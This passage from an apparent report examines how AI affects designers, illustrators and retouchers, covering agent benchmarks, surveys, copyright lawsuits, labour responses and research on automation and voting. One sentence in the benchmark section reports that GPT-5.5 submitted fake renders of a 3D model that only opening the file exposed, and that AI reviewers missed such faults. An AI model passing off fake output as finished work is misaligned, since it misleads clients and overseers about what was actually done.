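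People who never get started are even harder to count, because a study that follows existing freelancers cannot include someone who gave up before getting a first commission. Among employees, hiring cuts like those at the KOW Company in Dhaka may explain why *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* found fewer young workers but stable total employment.

Freelance platforms have the opposite problem, because they may exaggerate how much AI is affecting other workers. Freelancers in the early Upwork study earned an average of only about $200 a month on the site, so many were probably not living on it. Hui and colleagues warn against applying their estimates to ordinary jobs, where one person does many connected tasks. A salaried packaging designer may spend the morning generating pictures and the afternoon settling colours with a printing company, and the employer can't easily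 stop paying for only the picture work.

Employment of salaried graphic designers in the United States also fell, by 7.7 percent in the year to May 2025, but the drop may have causes other than AI. The freelance studies are better evidence that AI caused losses, because they compare work that was affected by AI with work that was less affected at the time the tools appeared.

### What AI can now finish on its own

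The early studies measured the effects of tools that could produce a picture or a paragraph. AI agents, which plan a task and carry it out with ordinary software, can now sometimes complete a whole commission. In *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues tested agents on 240 projects, mostly past commissions bought from freelancers. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Design, CAD and architecture make up a large part of the index.

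One brief requires three designs for an existing bathroom, six furniture layouts for an apartment, and an old floor plan traced to scale in CAD with walls, doors and windows aligned. Another requires two cheerful Halloween advertisements that include the client's recipe photos and a discount code. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* shows a jewellery project in which the client wants a copy of an engagement ring with a different centre stone.

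The agent gets the same brief and files as the professional. Three people then independently compare the results and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as the commissioned work. The agent succeeds only if a majority think its version is at least as good as the professional's, and it gets no partial credit for unfinished work such as a nearly complete floor plan.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. It completed the Halloween advertisements, and agents did relatively well on logos and other single images. They were much worse at work whose parts had to be consistent. Some drew floor plans that did not match the client's sketches, or showed a house that looked different from one view to the next. About 36 percent of the agents' submissions were incomplete and 46 percent were of poor quality.

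By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the best score, 16.1 percent. The previous record was 4.17 percent, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Export controls interrupted the test after 218 projects, but the model would have scored 14.6 percent even if it had failed all the remaining projects.

Some of the improvement came from a better setup for the agents. The Decoder reports that they had up to 24 hours for each project and more than 30 professional programs, including the 3D program Blender. A second agent acted as a demanding client and sent work back for revision. This setup makes it harder for researchers to tell how much the models themselves had improved, but it makes little difference to freelancers, since clients can use the same setup.

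Four months later the record more than doubled again. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives Fable 5.2 a score of 41.3 percent. In 13 months, agents had gone from matching the professional on one in 40 projects to matching the professional on about two in five.

That does not mean 41 percent of freelance work has gone. The index leaves out jobs that require talking to the client or working in a team, which are a large part of many designers' work. It also leaves out most kinds of writing, partly because AI could already do many of those projects, so the 41 percent could be too low for freelancing as a whole.

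Cost also matters. In the July test, Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each attempt. If every attempt had used the full amount, each success would have cost about $930, including the money spent on failures, which is more than the $633 that clients had paid for the average project. At a success rate of 41.3 percent, the same budget would mean about $360 per success. Actual spending may have been much lower, but the example shows how a higher success rate can suddenly make AI worth using for work that it could already sometimes do.

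### Correcting instead of making

Work that fails the index's test may still be useful to someone who can fix it. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested AI on tasks from their own research organisation, Epoch AI, including graphic design. They gave credit for each requirement the work met, rather than a pass or fail, and the best two models scored 65 percent on average. In November, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including Fable 5.2, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

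Unfinished work like this changes what clients ask people to do. Job listings for cleaning up AI output rose by 87 percent, according to a Guardian report discussed in Southern's *AI Slop Cleanup Job Listings Up 87%, Report Says* (2026). The growth rate doesn't show how many such jobs exist, and the total could still be small. Freelancers also complained that clients offered too little for the work. A client with a picture that looks nearly finished may expect to pay little for corrections, even if they take as long as starting again.

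In one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake pictures of its 3D model, and only someone who opened the model could tell. AI reviewers were bad at catching hidden faults like this, and 新智元 reports that they overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold. At least in July, clients still needed people who knew the software well enough to inspect the work, so the knowledge of an experienced drafter or 3D artist kept some of its value.

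Newspaper compositors and film strippers also spent a period correcting what computers produced, and both jobs shrank as the software improved. The work of correcting AI output could last longer if people generate enough of it. Between July and November 2026, the best agent's failure rate on the index fell from about 84 to 59 percent. If clients had given agents 43 percent more projects over that time, the number of failures would have stayed the same.

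Even if work remains plentiful, it could become worse for the people doing it. A retoucher has less say over composition and light when correcting someone else's picture than when making one. The evidence for a shift from making pictures to correcting them is still mostly job listings and complaints, and no one has measured how much of a typical designer's week now goes to corrections.

### Is this faster than photocomposition or CAD?

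AI's abilities have improved much faster than earlier tools spread. The New York Times used the Linotype until 1978, 16 years after the strike in which photocomposition was already an issue. CAD was still rare among Scottish architects in 1988, nearly a decade after British firms had begun using it. Image generators became widely available only in 2022.

Cost explains some of the difference. Prepress systems and early CAD were major investments, whereas a designer or client can use AI on a computer they already own. A freelancers' group also cannot delay the change as Local 6 did, because it has no control over which programs clients use.

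It is much less clear that AI has reduced work faster. Siddiq and Zhang found that demand fell 7 percent in a little over three years after ChatGPT. Even if this is the whole loss up to March 2026, it comes to about 2 percent a year, close to the rate at which American drafting jobs disappeared after 2006. Some falls have been steeper, such as KOW's loss of 15 percent of its workforce in a year, but that is one company doing unusually simple work.

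Their data also end before Fable 5 and its successor raised the index from about 4 percent to 41 percent, so the best measurements of lost work reflect much weaker AI than clients can use now. Clients may need time to change how they buy pictures and drawings, even when the software is ready.

The speed of the decline will largely determine whether employers dismiss salaried designers or just stop hiring. If employers filled none of the roughly 20,000 openings expected each year for American graphic designers, the occupation could shrink by about 7.5 percent a year with few dismissals, though beginners would find almost no jobs. Employment already fell by about that much in the year to May 2025. Freelancers lack this protection, because clients can cut their work at any time.

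## How are designers, illustrators and retouchers responding to AI?

In some recent surveys of visual workers, hardly anyone uses generative AI, while in others most people use it every week. The surveys reached different people, often through organisations with a stake in the answer. Most cover illustrators, photographers or "creatives" in general, and retouchers rarely appear as a separate group.

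### Refusers and regular users

*How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (Jiang, Taylor and Agnew, 2026) reports a survey of 378 people, including illustrators, graphic designers and tattoo artists, conducted between October 2025 and January 2026. Of those surveyed, 85 percent never used generative AI in their work and 92 percent strongly disliked it. A few used chatbots for side tasks such as transcribing meetings.

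The 85 percent figure probably exaggerates how many visual workers refuse AI. The researchers checked most participants' portfolios or other evidence, so the participants were almost certainly working artists. But the researchers recruited mainly through their own contacts and social media, and told people the survey was about AI's effects on the workplace, which probably attracted people with strong complaints. About two-thirds of participants identified as LGBTQ+ and a quarter as disabled. *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026), an interview study of 15 queer American artists, cites research in which transgender, non-binary and disabled Americans viewed AI much more negatively than other people did.

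Adobe, which sells AI image tools, found much more acceptance in a survey of nearly 2,000 people in the United States, Britain and Japan, not all of them professionals (*How creatives are thinking about AI*, 2026). The largest group, 41 percent, were open to AI but not fully convinced. Adobe reports that most of them used it at least weekly and that 86 percent called it positive for their work overall. Other respondents included enthusiasts, and experienced professionals who remained sceptical.

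People can use AI without approving of it. Hyperallergic's *In a New Documentary, Artists Get Candid About AI* reports on a survey of American arts graduates in which 90 percent were sceptical about AI output but about half used AI professionally. May (2026), in *The state of the creative industry 2026*, similarly describes a profession that uses AI tools it doesn't trust, based on a survey by the magazine Creative Boom. That survey had 882 respondents, mostly British and American, and nearly half had worked in the field for over a decade, according to Chatfield (2026).

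Designers may be more doubtful about AI than other creative workers. Dezeen's *Designers most likely among creatives to believe AI dulls creativity* reports that 81 percent of British designers in a University of Exeter survey believed AI dulled creativity, compared with 63 percent of writers and journalists. However, another question in the survey asked whether AI work "often feels homogenised" and is less likely to connect with audiences. That wording invites people to agree and asks about two things at once.

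The share of visual workers who use AI for something is probably much closer to half than to the 15 percent in Jiang and colleagues' survey. Creative Bloq reports that 3D artists were avoiding AI generators, so the share may be lower among them.

### Redrawing what AI made

In a 2026 survey by the Association of Illustrators, a British professional body, 46 percent of 549 illustrators said they had lost work because a client chose AI. *AI冲击插画行业* (2026), an article in the Beijing News, gives 32 percent for 2025. The increase is too large to be due to chance. But the question seems to have been whether illustrators had ever lost work to AI, so the share could rise each year even if clients were switching to AI at a steady rate.

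In its invitation, *AI and the Future of Illustration*, the association listed harms such as reduced fees and imitation of illustrators' styles, and said the results would help show politicians what was happening, so illustrators who had lost nothing had less reason to reply.

About 600 of the Association of Photographers' roughly 3,000 members answered its survey, and 58 percent of them had lost work to AI, according to PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026). If none of the other members had lost any, the share of all members would be about 12 percent. The photographers who replied also reported a 10 percent rise in income over the year, so some may have replaced the lost commissions with other work.

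The surveys from 2023 and 2024 were taken when clients had only begun to try AI tools. In January 2024, 26 percent of illustrators in a Society of Authors survey had already lost work to AI, according to the European Writers' Council's *SoA Survey UK* (2024). Most of the survey's 787 respondents were probably writers or translators. It also reached different people from the 2026 survey, so subtracting 26 from 46 does not reliably measure the change.

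By 2026, AI had also changed the commissions that illustrators still received. In the Association of Illustrators' survey, 62 percent had received AI-generated images in a client's brief or reference pictures. Clients had asked 36 percent to copy, alter or redraw an AI picture. *Quase metade dos ilustradores britânicos, incluindo quadrinistas, já perdeu trabalho* (Corrêa de Brito, 2026) reports that comics artists were among those hired to do this.

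When an illustrator redraws a client's AI picture, the client and the software have already settled the composition. This is close to Braverman's separation of conception from execution. Clients may have a legal reason to want the redrawing, since the US Copyright Office won't register purely AI-generated works. *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Supreme Court let that position stand in March 2026.

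Sixty percent of illustrators who considered themselves part of a marginalised group had lost work to AI, compared with 36 percent of the others. The association also blamed a weak economy and years of tight creative budgets for illustrators' difficulties.

### Who made this picture?

Visual workers now sometimes have to prove that they made their own work. One artist in Jiang and colleagues' survey recorded the process of making most pieces after seeing people falsely accuse others of using AI. A scientific illustrator said that art directors would immediately blacklist anyone they caught using AI. Compositors often defended the standing of their trade, but nobody asked them to prove that they had set the type themselves.

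*Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art* (2025) followed a small group of Chinese digital painters from 2021 to 2025. In 2022 they found AI pictures hollow, and one called them "visual gibberish". They also feared losing recognition for their own work. From 2022 to 2024 they adopted the tools for practical reasons, but in 2025 they began to reconsider. The published ratings cover only nine people, five of them professionals, but they show that the same person can refuse AI one year and use it the next.

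Of these objections, AI's poor quality was the easiest for developers to overcome, while those about authorship and pay lasted longer. *Where Does the Human End?* (2026), which also covers five years of Chinese digital painting, found that concerns about authorship, labour and copyright still limited what painters were willing to do with AI. It also cites research in which artists who opposed AI adopted it under market pressure, so painters who now use AI may still object to it.

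Adobe's *The Future of Creative Work* reports that some creative professionals use AI to keep their work original. They compare their ideas with the AI's output and start again if it has produced the same idea.

Others are optimistic about their careers. In Jiang and colleagues' survey, 17 percent felt positive about the future, usually because they expected customers to value human work, thought AI's effects would pass or trusted themselves to adapt. An illustrator who also made traditional prints said AI art had brought in more customers. Makridis (2026) found that artists used AI mostly in the early stages of a project, and that frequent users were both more satisfied and more burnt out. This doesn't show that AI caused either feeling, since people with more work may use AI more.

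### Clients, bosses and control

Employees seem to face more pressure to use AI than freelancers do. About a third of Jiang and colleagues' participants said their clients or superiors encouraged its use, a third said they discouraged it, and the rest reported neither. The encouragement came mostly in formal jobs. One employee's former boss had said people who wanted a future in the company needed to embrace AI. Most of those who said they were discouraged were freelancers or dealt directly with clients, who worried about copyright, quality and their reputations.

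A salaried designer who objects to AI may have to argue with a manager or leave, while a freelancer with enough work can choose clients who don't want it. New York's printers did not need that freedom, because their union could refuse the machine for all of them.

In the same survey, 99 percent of visual workers disliked generative AI, but only 54 percent said it had reduced their income. This fits the idea that workers resent losing control even when their pay holds up. But 80 percent felt they were competing with AI, so many may have been angry about losses they expected. They also had a grievance that earlier trades did not have in this form.

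### A machine trained on its competitors' pictures

An image generator learns from huge numbers of pictures paired with descriptions. In a common method, the developer adds random noise to the pictures and trains the model to remove it, until the model can turn noise into a new picture that fits a description. Developers took many of the training pictures from the web without asking or paying the people who made them.

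Image generators depend on existing pictures, and most illustrators never had a contract with the companies that used theirs. Frederick Taylor also collected what machinists knew, but the company that studied them also employed them. The Linotype copied what compositors did without needing the pages they had already set.

Five British organisations representing musicians, writers, performers, photographers and illustrators made this complaint in a joint report. Creative Boom's *Brave New World?* quotes one campaigner who described creators as being in "competition with systems built on their own intellectual property". In the illustrators' survey, 98 percent said companies should get permission before training on copyrighted pictures. They also wanted payment, and wanted developers to be more open about what they had used.

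Creative workers disagree about licensing their work. Publishers Weekly reports that in an earlier survey of 13,574 British authors, about 81 percent would have welcomed a collective licence, in which one body grants permission for many authors and shares out the fees. But 89.9 percent of the photographers surveyed in 2026 would not license their pictures for training. The questions may have differed, but an agreement that satisfied most writers could still anger most photographers.

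### Is the training lawful?

Developers say training on published work is lawful, and a model learns general patterns from pictures much as an art student does. In October 2026, Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt asked an American court to dismiss a lawsuit over about 104,000 car photographs. They argued that the training was fair use and that the models' pictures copied only a photographic "look", according to PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026).

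Fair use is an American rule that allows some copying without permission. Courts consider the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much someone took and the effect on the market for the original.

Comparing an AI model to a student is persuasive when the issue is style, since one illustrator may legally work in another's manner. The comparison is much weaker when the issue is the effect on the market, because a student takes years to learn and can then do one person's work, while a company can sell pictures from one model to millions of customers.

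In a 2025 case over Anthropic's use of books, William Alsup, a federal judge in California, likened training a model to teaching schoolchildren to write. Vince Chhabria, another federal judge in California, rejected that comparison the same year in a case over Meta's use of books, because one model can produce countless competing works. Both judges still ruled for the developer on training. Chhabria did so because the authors suing Meta had offered too little evidence of harm to their market.

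Judge Alsup did not excuse Anthropic for keeping a library of pirated books, and the company later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case. This is the largest sum that creative workers and publishers have won from an AI company, but the case was about books, so the settlement does little for most illustrators and designers.

The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, argues that AI training has no transformative purpose, meaning that it does not put the original work to a sufficiently new use. It also argues that unlicensed training costs owners money, because companies can already buy licences for training data. It made these arguments in October 2026 in a case against OpenAI, which had asked the judge to rule without a trial.

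Copyright owners had a stronger result the month before. An appeals court upheld a ruling that Ross Intelligence had infringed copyright by training a legal research service on material from Westlaw, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides With Thomson Reuters In Battle Over AI Training* (2026). But the court stressed that this was not a generative AI case, as Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* notes. Ross's service also competed directly with Westlaw, so an illustrator would still have to show comparable harm.

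### The artists' own case

In January 2023, the cartoonist Sarah Andersen and other artists brought the first American class action against image-generation companies. They are suing Stability AI, Midjourney, DeviantArt and Runway. A class action lets a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, which helps freelancers who can't afford to sue separately, but the court must first agree that their claims are similar enough.

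PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) reports that the hearing on that question is set for 29 September 2027, with no trial date yet. The artists requested the latest delay. The case has gone on for almost four years without producing any payment or limit on training. In that time, image generators have gone from a novelty to a feature of ordinary design software.

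Large companies are suing too. In August 2026, Disney, Warner Bros. and NBCUniversal were fighting Midjourney's attempt to narrow their case, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. The studios have far more money than Andersen and the other artists, and a victory could help establish what image generators may copy. But studios usually own what their employees draw, so any damages would go to them, and they could still use AI to replace their artists.

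Getty Images, which licenses photographs, lost its main copyright claim against Stability AI in Britain's High Court in 2025. It took its case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. Getty had dropped its claim about training because it could not show that the training took place in Britain, so the appeal will not settle whether a company may train AI on copyrighted pictures there.

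### What British campaigners won

The British government once favoured letting developers train AI on copyrighted work unless the owner opted out. Freelancers would have had to find out who was using their pictures and then object. Musicians, writers and visual artists campaigned against the plan, and in March 2026 the government said it no longer preferred that option.

This is probably visual workers' clearest success, though they shared it with much more famous people. ALCS's *If authors can't make a living, we will all be poorer* (2026) mentions Elton John and Paul McCartney among the critics. Illustrators would have struggled to get as much attention alone. According to an opinion article in The Bookseller, they are less valued in publishing than authors and have less influence.

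The campaigners have so far stopped a change they opposed, but they have not won the one they wanted. Edward Phelan's petition, *Protect creators' rights*, asked for a law requiring developers to disclose the copyrighted works they train on. It passed the 10,000 signatures needed for a government reply but was far short of the 100,000 needed for Parliament to consider a debate. In August 2026 the government replied that it was still reviewing the matter and would change copyright law only if confident that the changes would work for creators, AI companies and the wider economy.

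In an October letter, *AI and copyright* (House of Commons, 2026), Caroline Dinenage, chair of the Commons culture committee, asked which minister was responsible for the issue. She also asked about progress on labelling AI content and on collective licensing for independent creators.

### Labels, boycotts and contracts

Artists and event organisers have also tried to separate human work from AI work. According to one artist in Jiang and colleagues' survey, many conventions ban AI pictures from the areas where artists sell their work. Such a ban protects a small market, and organisers can enforce it by looking at the work on display. Online, a "human-made" label is only as reliable as the evidence for it. Of the photographers surveyed, 96.1 percent wanted labels on AI images, which would put the burden on the people who use AI.

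Artists have protested against platforms since December 2022, when they filled the portfolio site ArtStation with anti-AI images. The site responded with a tag that artists could use to forbid AI training on their work, but the tag only works if developers respect it. Foley (2026) reports that ArtStation was taking further action against AI art nearly four years later. Other artists have boycotted software. One illustrator stopped using Adobe's programs for fear that Adobe would train AI on clients' work, while another participant avoided updating Photoshop. These boycotts let people act on their principles, but there is little sign that they have reduced the use of AI.

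Unions have won more definite terms. American screenwriters went on strike for 148 days in 2023, and their contract now prevents studios from requiring them to use AI. In 2024 the Animation Guild, which represents artists at Hollywood studios, won rights to notice and consultation about AI, but not a ban on using it to replace people. Most freelance illustrators have no such contract, and the studio agreements don't cover other clients, such as a restaurant that wants a cheap menu.

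Some artists try to protect their pictures with Glaze and Nightshade, two tools from the University of Chicago. Glaze makes small changes to an image so that a model misreads its style, while Nightshade tries to make a model learn the wrong association, such as confusing dogs with cats. Researchers have since found ways to remove or weaken this protection, and neither tool can recover pictures that developers have already copied. Jiang and colleagues say there has been too little research on how artists use these tools.

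Photographers can also protect their pictures by taking them down. The Association of Photographers found that the number of publicly visible photos on its members' websites fell by 46 percent, which it thinks is most likely due to worries about AI companies copying them. Taking pictures down may keep new ones out of training, but it makes finding clients harder for photographers who rely on an online portfolio.

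### Who offers retraining?

Software companies and governments offer much of the available training. Adobe teaches AI and content creation through its online academy, and the British government and technology companies have promised basic AI training to millions of workers by 2030. These courses are easier to access than the printing schools that unions once ran. But Adobe also wants people to learn its own products, and basic AI training is not designed for an illustrator who has lost half of a year's commissions.

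It is hard to find good evidence that such courses raise visual workers' earnings. Adobe's *How AI Is Redistributing Creative Work* (2026) compared American job postings six months apart and found that employers had become more explicit about wanting AI skills and that postings for creative professionals had risen. Adobe calls this redistribution rather than replacement, but six months is too short to establish a trend, and job postings leave out most freelance work. They also don't show whether people who took a course were more likely to get the job.

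Time is another obstacle, especially for freelancers. The American survey of arts graduates raises the question of who has the time, trust, training and working conditions to make AI useful. Training also doesn't address the objections of people who can use AI but refuse to because of how developers built it. Some artists in Jiang and colleagues' survey had tried Midjourney or similar tools early on, then stopped when they learned where the training pictures came from.

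### Why they can't strike like printers

Unlike New York's newspaper printers, most visual workers have no union. Only 12 percent of the artists in Jiang and colleagues' survey belonged to a union or similar body, although 38 percent worked in an industry that had one. More than half felt AI had reduced their own bargaining power.

Even when freelancers agree, their options are limited. In the United States, independent contractors may break competition law if they set prices together, while employees' unions are exempt.

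This explains why visual workers have relied so heavily on courts and politicians. A class action or a campaign for consent can represent people who have never met and have no common employer. But these efforts depend on judges and ministers, who don't have to act quickly, and an AI company can keep selling its product while the artists wait for a hearing.

Visual workers also gain less leverage by refusing to work. If illustrators in Britain stopped drawing, clients could still use AI models trained on the illustrators' existing pictures.

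## Does losing work to technology change how people vote?

Visual workers who can't strike can still vote, and so can everyone else whose work AI might take over. Elections are seldom about technology, so researchers ask whether people whose work is more exposed to robots, computers or AI vote differently from other people, even if they don't connect their vote to technology.

Most research on this question is about robots and computers. Gallego and Kurer (2022), in *Automation, Digitalization, and Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace*, reviewed it and found that people who lose out to technology tend to turn against the political status quo and towards the populist radical right in particular. Radical-right parties want tighter borders, oppose ethnic diversity and are often impatient with representative institutions. Gallego and Kurer also found that technology creates a larger group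 of winners, who tend to support the status quo.

### Robots and the radical right

A survey that asks people about their current job can miss the workers whom automation has hurt most. A machine operator who lost a factory job and now works as a cleaner would seem safe from robots. In *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021) therefore estimated which jobs each person would probably have had before robots became common. They based this on the person's characteristics, such as skill level, and on the jobs that existed in the region at the time. They then took account of how easily machines could do each job and how quickly the country was adopting robots.

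The study covers 13 western European countries from 1999 to 2015. According to Bocconi University, where the three researchers worked, voters at the 75th percentile of exposure were 3.5 percentage points more likely to support the radical right than voters at the 25th percentile. This is a large difference because average support was only about 5 percent.

People more exposed to robots also felt worse off, were less likely to have a permanent contract and were less satisfied with their government and with democracy. The link between exposure and radical-right voting remained after the researchers allowed for opposition to immigration, traditional values and fear of losing status. This is a demanding test, because robots might cause some of those attitudes.

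Workers exposed to automation turned right, even though left-wing parties usually offer more help to people who lose their jobs. In PsyPost's *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*, Stanig suggests that the decline of trade unions is part of the reason. The team was still collecting data to test this idea.

### Did robots decide the 2016 election?

Frey, Berger and Chen (2018), in *Political machinery*, studied the American presidential election of 2016, in which Trump barely mentioned technology. They compared more than 3,000 counties, using an estimate of how many robots local employers had added since 2011. There was no direct count for each area, so they worked it out from the industries in which local people were employed:

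exposure = sum over industries of (share of local workers in the industry × robots added nationally per thousand workers in that industry)

For example, if a tenth of an area's workers make cars and the car industry has added 20 robots per thousand workers, car-making adds 2 to the area's exposure. The average exposure across counties was 0.82.

Robots, imports and factory closures often affect the same towns, so the researchers had to separate their effects, adjusting for more differences between counties at each step. The table shows how much more the Republican share of the vote rose between 2012 and 2016 for each extra robot per thousand workers.

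| What the comparison allows for | Extra rise in Republican share |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 2.0 points |
| Unemployment, population, age, education and ethnicity | 1.0 |
| Also the importance of manufacturing and construction | 1.2 |
| Also Chinese imports, routine jobs and jobs that could move abroad | 1.2 |
| Also differences between states | 0.5 |

Allowing for trade hardly changed the result, so Chinese imports are unlikely to be the hidden cause. Differences between counties and states together account for much more of the original association, almost three-quarters.

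Other local shocks could still have affected both robot adoption and votes, so Frey and colleagues predicted each area's exposure from its industries in 1980, which could not reflect a plant closure in 2013. This raised the final estimate from 0.5 to 1.3 points. They also tried using robot adoption in ten European countries, since local troubles in Ohio would not affect how many robots European factories bought, but the result was too imprecise to be useful once all the other factors were included. Even the 1980 method is reliable only if old manufacturing areas had no other reason to move towards Trump, which is hard to guarantee.

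The researchers then estimated what would have happened if exposure had grown 95 percent less. With the higher estimate of 1.3 points, Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, and with them the presidency, but her margin in Pennsylvania would have been just 0.01 percent of the vote. With the estimate of 0.5, only Michigan would have changed hands, and Trump would still have won with 290 electoral votes instead of 306. The evidence that robots helped Trump in some places is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they decided the election.

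### Keeping a job and losing status

People may vote differently because they have lost income or because they feel they are falling behind. In *The Declining Middle*, Kurer (2020) tried to separate these reasons by following routine workers, such as clerks and machine operators, in Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Routine workers make up about 25 to 30 percent of the workforce in rich democracies.

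Routine jobs have declined mainly because people retire and employers hire fewer replacements. Many existing workers keep their jobs and can appear stable, but their occupation is shrinking while other groups catch up or pull ahead. Kurer compared workers who stayed in routine work with those who left it in different ways, including through unemployment.

People who stay in routine work may differ from people who leave, for example in age or education. Kurer weighted the comparison to reduce such differences. If most young, well-educated clerks leave, the few who stay count for more, so that the stayers as a group look more like the leavers.

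Kurer found that a sense of relative decline drove support for right-wing populists, not unemployment or severe hardship. Staying in a vulnerable occupation made people more concerned about their place in society and more receptive to nostalgic, socially conservative politics. People who lost their jobs tended to make economic demands instead. In an earlier version from 2017, Kurer reported that support for conservative and right-wing populist parties faded when people left routine work, whether they moved to something better or worse.

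This explanation differs from the idea that automation angers people by making them poor. It doesn't necessarily contradict the study by Anelli and colleagues, because their measure combines people who would have kept their old jobs with people who would have lost them. The radical-right votes could have come mostly from those who kept their jobs.

Research on income supports part of Kurer's argument. *Who is left behind* measures people's position in the income distribution separately from changes in their own finances and finds that falling behind others is linked to radical-right voting. A worker whose pay rises by 2 percent while everyone else's rises by 10 percent has fallen behind without becoming poorer.

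Evidence on how people see their own status is less clear. In *Rising income inequality and the relative decline in subjective social status*, Nolan and Weisstanner examined Germany and the United States between 1980 and 2018. Working-class people did not place themselves lower on the social ladder than before, but their perceived status did fall relative to that of other classes. This fits Kurer's emphasis on relative decline, but it counts against the common claim that the working class sees itself as lower in society than it used to.

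If Kurer is right, better unemployment benefits may do little to reduce support for the populist right, because many of its voters haven't lost their jobs. Similarly, New York's newspaper printers had lifetime guarantees that protected their wages, yet they felt unwanted and had too little to do. But losing status is different from losing control over work, and Kurer's study does not show how workers vote when they lose control over the pace of a job that others still admire.

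### The people who gained

Studies of only the workers threatened by technology can exaggerate its effect on elections. *Neither Left Behind nor Superstar* (Gallego, Kurer and Schöll, 2022) covers the British workforce as a whole. It combines surveys that followed the same people between 1997 and 2017 with data on their industries' investment in computers, software and communications equipment.

The researchers compared each person's politics when their industry had more of this equipment and when it had less. This rules out explanations such as upbringing or a lifelong attachment to one party, because these stay the same as the industry changes. Other things that happened to the person in those years could still explain a change in their politics, so the researchers also used an instrumental-variable method, like the one based on 1980 industries in the American study.

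Computers raised wages for workers with middle and high levels of education, without causing substantially more unemployment. As their industries digitalised, these workers became more likely to vote, to support the Conservative Party and to support whichever party was in government. Labour governed until 2010, so for much of the period one of these last two effects favoured the Conservatives and the other favoured Labour. There was also some evidence that unskilled workers moved towards right-wing populists.

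Gallego and colleagues note that British parties said very little about digitalisation in their manifestos. They argue that digitalisation can still affect votes, because people may become more satisfied with the government when their pay goes up. For example, a graphic designer who gained work from desktop publishing could have voted for the government for this reason without thinking about the technology.

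Technology can also change who lives and works in an area. Schöll and Kurer (2023), in *How technological change affects regional voting patterns*, studied 324 West German counties in elections from 1994 to 2017. Counties that invested more in computers and software lost some manufacturing and routine jobs but gained more jobs in services. The Greens and the Left party gained support in these counties, while the centre-right and the radical right lost support.

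The effects were small. A typical increase in computer investment went with a 0.19 percentage point rise in the Green vote. For robots, the estimated gain was about 0.7 points over the whole period, when the Greens usually received less than 10 percent of the vote. But the robot results were much less certain, and most of the effect disappeared when Schöll and Kurer took computers into account.

An area can move left even while its threatened workers move right, if those workers become a smaller share of its voters. Suppose half of a town's voters do routine work, and the radical right has the support of 10 percent of them and 4 percent of everyone else, for a total of 7 percent. If its support among routine workers rises to 13 percent but they shrink to 30 percent of voters, and its support among everyone else stays the same, its total falls to 6.7 percent.

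This helps reconcile the German results with those from the United States and western Europe as a whole. Anelli and colleagues tried to measure how exposed individuals voted, while Schöll and Kurer measured how places voted. New jobs also matter. Research cited by Schöll and Kurer, and also by Frey and colleagues, found that robots reduced employment and wages in American areas, whereas German areas gained enough service jobs to offset the manufacturing jobs they lost.

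### Why voters may blame something else

The political scientist Baobao Zhang found in an experiment that learning about automation did not change people's policy preferences. If people resented technology itself, learning more about it should have changed those preferences, so the result is some evidence against the view that fear of machines leads to political demands by itself.

However, the experiment tested the effect of reading about automation, which is very different from working for years in a shrinking trade. The voting studies measured the effect of economic change itself. A factory worker who lost a job to a robot could blame immigrants, turn to the radical right, and still not change their views after reading a paragraph about robots.

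Gallego and Kurer give three reasons why workers might blame immigration or trade for harm caused by technology. Technological change is complicated and hard to see. People find conflicts between groups a more convincing explanation than a change in production methods. Some politicians also have more to gain from blaming foreigners than from blaming computers.

Compositors could see the machines that replaced them, but they still often directed their anger at other people. Nineteenth-century printers blamed women and half-trained apprentices, and New York's printers resented the journalists' union. Workers may blame the wrong cause even more easily when the software replacing them is out of sight in a client's office.

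### Why studies of AI disagree

Research on AI and voting is newer, and three studies reach different conclusions. *How does AI automation impact workers' political behaviour?* (Padilla) links AI exposure to support for the radical right. *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* (Lall, 2026) finds that workers exposed to AI are less favourable to the populist right and more favourable to the mainstream right. *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption* (Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues, 2025) finds that demand for AI skills helped the American Democrats.

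| Study | Where | Measure of AI | Who gained support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padilla | 26 European countries | Overlap between patents and the tasks in each occupation | Radical right |
| Lall | Western Europe | Exposure of each occupation | Mainstream right |
| Antoniades and colleagues | US counties | Share of job advertisements asking for AI skills | Democrats |

Padilla used three rounds of the European Social Survey, conducted between 2016 and 2022. Nearly all the interviews took place before image generators reached a wide public, and all took place before ChatGPT. The study therefore shows how people in occupations that AI might affect voted, not how they reacted to the AI tools that clients and employers use now. Padilla's analysis suggests that the link between exposure and voting arises because exposed workers trust politicians less and blame migration for their difficulties.

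Lall observes that workers highly exposed to AI tend to expect it to raise their earnings and improve their prospects. Someone who expects to earn more has less reason to want the government to redistribute income. Using original experiments and existing data, Lall found that exposed workers were less supportive of redistribution and of left-wing parties. They were also less supportive of the populist right, which has increasingly favoured welfare spending in Western Europe.

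The two European studies may disagree partly because they cover different countries. Padilla's 26 countries go well beyond Western Europe, and radical-right parties in Poland or Hungary face different opponents from those in France. The studies may also count different workers as exposed to AI. Padilla's score is based on patents, while other measures compare AI's abilities with those each job requires. Well-paid office workers tend to score highly on these other measures, and many of them supported the mainstream right long before they knew about AI.

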